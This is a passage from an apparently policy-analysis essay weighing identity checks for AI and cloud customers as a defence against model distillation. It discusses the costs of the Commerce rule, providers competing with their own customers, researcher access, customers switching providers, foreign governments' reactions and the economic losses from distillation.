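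Commerce considered exempting small cloud companies but decided against it. It estimated that the draft rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year in total, according to the Federal Register (2024). The range is wide largely because Commerce didn't know how many firms the rule would cover. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* gives the estimates as about 25 core providers, or almost 2,000 firms if resellers are included. Most resellers are small, but Commerce argued that attackers could use any unregulated firm to reach the wider network. The same reasoning applies to distillation, since distillers would know to use small aggregators if those were exempt.

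Commerce instead offered small firms other kinds of relief. A reseller could adopt its supplier's identification programme by agreement. A provider could also avoid the identity checks by running an approved programme to deter abuse. In *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024), the Institute for Security and Technology saw promise in this alternative, which several providers might run together. It asked Commerce to set out the minimum requirements and to give providers a fair process before withdrawing an exemption. GAO reports that some firms in banking have suggested a shared source of customer information so that each bank doesn't have to collect the same documents. An aggregator could use a similar service to check a company once for several AI developers.

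Commerce received nearly 500 comments on the draft, as Friedman reported in *BSA’s Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*. Some commenters, including Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in its *IaaS KYC RFI Response* (2024), supported the checks as long as they didn't cost providers too much. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought the checks would achieve little. It cited a 2023 report by a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which concluded that identifying foreign cloud customers probably wouldn't reduce attacks and would enlarge the market for stolen identities. The committee studied hackers who rent servers, not distillation.

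Small aggregators might also lose their suppliers. In a survey covering 2014 to 2016, GAO found that 40 of 86 banks had closed at least one money-transfer company's account for reasons related to money laundering. Some of these companies had not supplied enough information, and some banks found that compliance made such accounts unprofitable. An AI developer that became responsible for an aggregator's customers might likewise find small aggregators unprofitable and keep only the two or three largest.

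### Checking customers who may be competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic often compete with their own customers, because many of those customers build AI products, whereas a bank rarely competes with its account holders. Both AI companies also restrict what customers may build. In its *K12 Terms* for schools, Anthropic forbids customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" unless it expressly approves. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reproduces the same clause from Anthropic's commercial terms. Under a June 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Services Agreement*, customers may not "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI’s products and services" unless OpenAI permits it.

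Anthropic's restriction is broader because it covers products as well as models. Suppose Ana builds a tool that uses Claude to find flaws in her clients' software, and Anthropic sells a similar tool. She hasn't trained a model, but Anthropic might still consider her tool a competing product. If she had applied for Red Team Access, she would also have described her staff, experience and planned work to Anthropic. The Cato Institute warns that such descriptions could expose a company's plans for new products.

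An AI company could use this information to refuse a rival and call it a safety decision. The rival would have trouble proving otherwise, because it might not be able to find out why it was refused. OpenAI refused the security researcher after a successful Persona check, and the researcher could not find out why.

AI developers don't need identity checks to exclude their largest rivals. According to *Anthropic ToS Changes 2025*, a web page whose claims are hard to confirm, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's API access in August 2025. Two months earlier, with less than a week's notice, it had cut off nearly all the Claude capacity it supplied directly to Windsurf, a coding software company. Anthropic already knew who both customers were. Identity checks would probably affect a small company more if Anthropic had not yet recognised it as a rival.

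The companies can reply that they permit some distillation and help customers do it. In October 2024, according to the technology site Techzine, OpenAI published instructions for distilling its leading models through its own API. An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* let customers use its models' answers to train software that classifies data, provided they didn't distribute or sell that software. Customers could also use the answers to fine-tune OpenAI's own models.

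Under those older terms, a shop could train a program to sort its customers' complaints but couldn't sell it to other shops. It could also fine-tune a small OpenAI model as a shopping assistant, but would have to keep paying OpenAI to use it. If the shop trained an open-weight model for the same job, OpenAI might consider it a competing model. These exceptions show that OpenAI doesn't object to distillation itself. They do little to address the complaint about competition, because the permitted models either aren't sold or remain OpenAI products.

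A government that required KYC checks could forbid sellers from using the information for any other purpose. It could also have an independent company check customers and tell the AI developer only whether they had passed. That would work well for checking identity and ownership, but it would be harder for sensitive cybersecurity work, where someone has to understand what the customer plans to do. Refused customers would also need a way to appeal to someone other than a competitor.

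### Research and open models

Researchers were using distillation long before it became the subject of a trade dispute. Techzine traces it to 2006, when Rich Caruana and his colleagues trained a small model on labels produced by a larger one. In 2019 researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, distilled Google's BERT language model into DistilBERT, which was 40 percent smaller and 60 percent faster but kept 97 percent of BERT's performance. Google had published BERT, so the researchers did not need an account. Much academic work on distillation could continue in this way, using open-weight models as teachers, which Lambert says are sometimes better anyway.

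Researchers who evaluate a closed model can't substitute another one. To find out whether Claude gives dangerous medical advice, they have to test Claude. Suppose a university team asks 5,000 questions ten times each to see how much the answers vary. That makes 50,000 exchanges. Software would send the prompts at high speed, and many would be nearly identical, so a provider could easily mistake the study for distillation. With a limit of 1,000 exchanges a month, one verified researcher would need more than four years to finish it.

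Developers of open models may need even more output. If a single closed model had written all 20 billion tokens of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set in exchanges of 10,000 tokens, the Allen Institute would have needed 2 million exchanges. That is more than half as many as Anthropic attributed to Moonshot in February 2026, and about 13 times as many as it attributed to DeepSeek.

A provider therefore can't distinguish open research from a distillation campaign by the volume of requests, and their content might look alike. How the customer gets access is more informative. The Allen Institute could apply under its own name, use one account and describe its project in advance, whereas Moonshot used hundreds of fraudulent accounts. The provider could then compare the institute's requests with the project description. This process would work better for a well-known institute than for a doctoral student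 with no publications or a new laboratory abroad.

But knowing who the researchers are doesn't settle whether the provider should approve their work. A provider might call Olmo 3 a competitor, because anyone can download it and use it for some of the same jobs as a paid model. And if the institute released 2 million of Claude's answers as part of its training data, a developer in Beijing could train on them without opening an account. Anthropic could approve the project on condition that the answers stayed private, but then other researchers couldn't check the work fully or build on it.

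The proposed exemptions cover only some of this work. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and other AI researchers asked companies for a "safe harbor", a promise not to sue or suspend people who test models for safety in good faith. That would help evaluators but not people who train models on those models' answers. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* proposes putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Commerce Department's Entity List, with an exception for discussions of AI safety and risk. Neither proposal would let a university publish a general-purpose model trained on Claude's answers. Anthropic could choose to allow it under its approval clause.

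### Where customers might go

Many commentators predict that identity checks will drive customers away, but they offer little evidence. Forrester expects some Claude users to move to companies that don't ask for ID, or to run models themselves with software like Ollama. The Cato Institute thinks enforcement would burden start-ups most, and that this could protect the established AI companies from competition or push users towards open-weight models. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition predicts that businesses will choose foreign cloud companies, which could charge less because they wouldn't have to pay for the checks. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, warned with several other groups that the draft rule could make people abroad trust American cloud providers less. The Coalition and SIIA both represent companies that would have to pay for the checks or might lose business because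 of them.

The best evidence of switching concerns customers who were trying to avoid restrictions. Zhipu's staff switched to models with weaker safeguards when Fable's safeguards hindered them. Chinese developers have also carried training data to data centres in Southeast Asia to use American chips, according to Just Security. Both groups had much stronger reasons to move than an ordinary customer whom Anthropic asks for a passport.

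If even a few customers left because of the checks, a provider could lose more in sales than it spent on checking. A customer who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year, enough to pay for 160 checks at $1.50 each. If a provider checked a million such customers and 2 percent left, it would spend $1.5 million on the checks and lose $4.8 million a year in sales. Providers therefore have a good commercial reason to check only a small share of their customers.

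Customers who want to avoid the checks also need a suitable alternative. For translation or simple coding, an open-weight model may be good enough. A company that rents thousands of chips has fewer choices. Allison and Triolo reported in 2024 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about two-thirds of the roughly $180 billion global cloud infrastructure market. Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu were their main challengers in some countries, particularly poorer ones. If American checks drove a Brazilian company from Amazon to Alibaba, the United States would learn less about that customer, and Alibaba would gain revenue it could spend on its own models.

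### Foreign governments and American suppliers

Some of America's allies were already worried in 2024 about depending on American cloud companies. Allison and Triolo thought other governments might object to the draft rule unless they understood how the US government would decide which foreign customers to cut off. A group of French AI experts warned President Emmanuel Macron that the American plans could "reinforce American dominance" by slowing AI development elsewhere. Allison and Triolo thought the French objections might partly reflect the influence of Mistral AI, a French developer that competes with American ones. They also thought the rule could help European politicians who wanted security standards that favoured local cloud companies.

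The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 made the risk much clearer, because foreign customers had no say in the American order behind it. If Anthropic had known each user's nationality, it could have kept serving Americans. But the government would then have had less reason to end the restriction quickly, since few American customers would have been complaining. Better identity checks could make future cut-offs of foreigners easier to impose and maintain.

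A foreign government can reduce this risk by supporting local developers or by making sure important services can also run on an open-weight model. Both options cost money, and the open-weight model may perform worse.

### The cost of leaving distillation alone

Supporters of stronger action argue that unchecked distillation does harm too. Just Security points out that American developers spend billions of dollars on training and try to recover it through subscriptions and API fees. They can charge those fees only while competitors can't offer something similar. When a Chinese developer distils their models and publishes the result, the article calls this "a large-scale subsidy of the global AI market at U.S. developers’ expense". Techzine agrees that distillation could prevent developers from recovering their investments, though it considers this mainly a problem for the AI companies in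 the short term.

The size of the loss is unknown because the companies have disclosed numbers of accounts and exchanges but not lost sales. It would depend on how much the developer earns each month and how much sooner distillation lets a similar, cheaper model appear. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $150 million a month above its running costs until such a competitor appears. If that takes nine months, the developer earns $1.35 billion. If distillation shortens the period to seven months, the developer earns $1.05 billion, barely covering the cost of training, and might spend less on its next model.

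Part of the lost $300 million would go to customers as lower prices, so not all of it would be a loss to society. The larger concern is that useful models might never be built. Techzine has little sympathy for the American developers, because they trained on other people's writing without asking. That is a reasonable complaint about fairness, but lower returns could still discourage investment in new models.

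If identity checks delayed the cheaper model by two weeks, the developer in the example would avoid losing about $75 million, which could easily pay for its own checks. Aggregators would have to pay for their checks without sharing in that benefit, and researchers would have to wait for approval. A government that made the checks compulsory could require large developers to cover some of the aggregators' costs.
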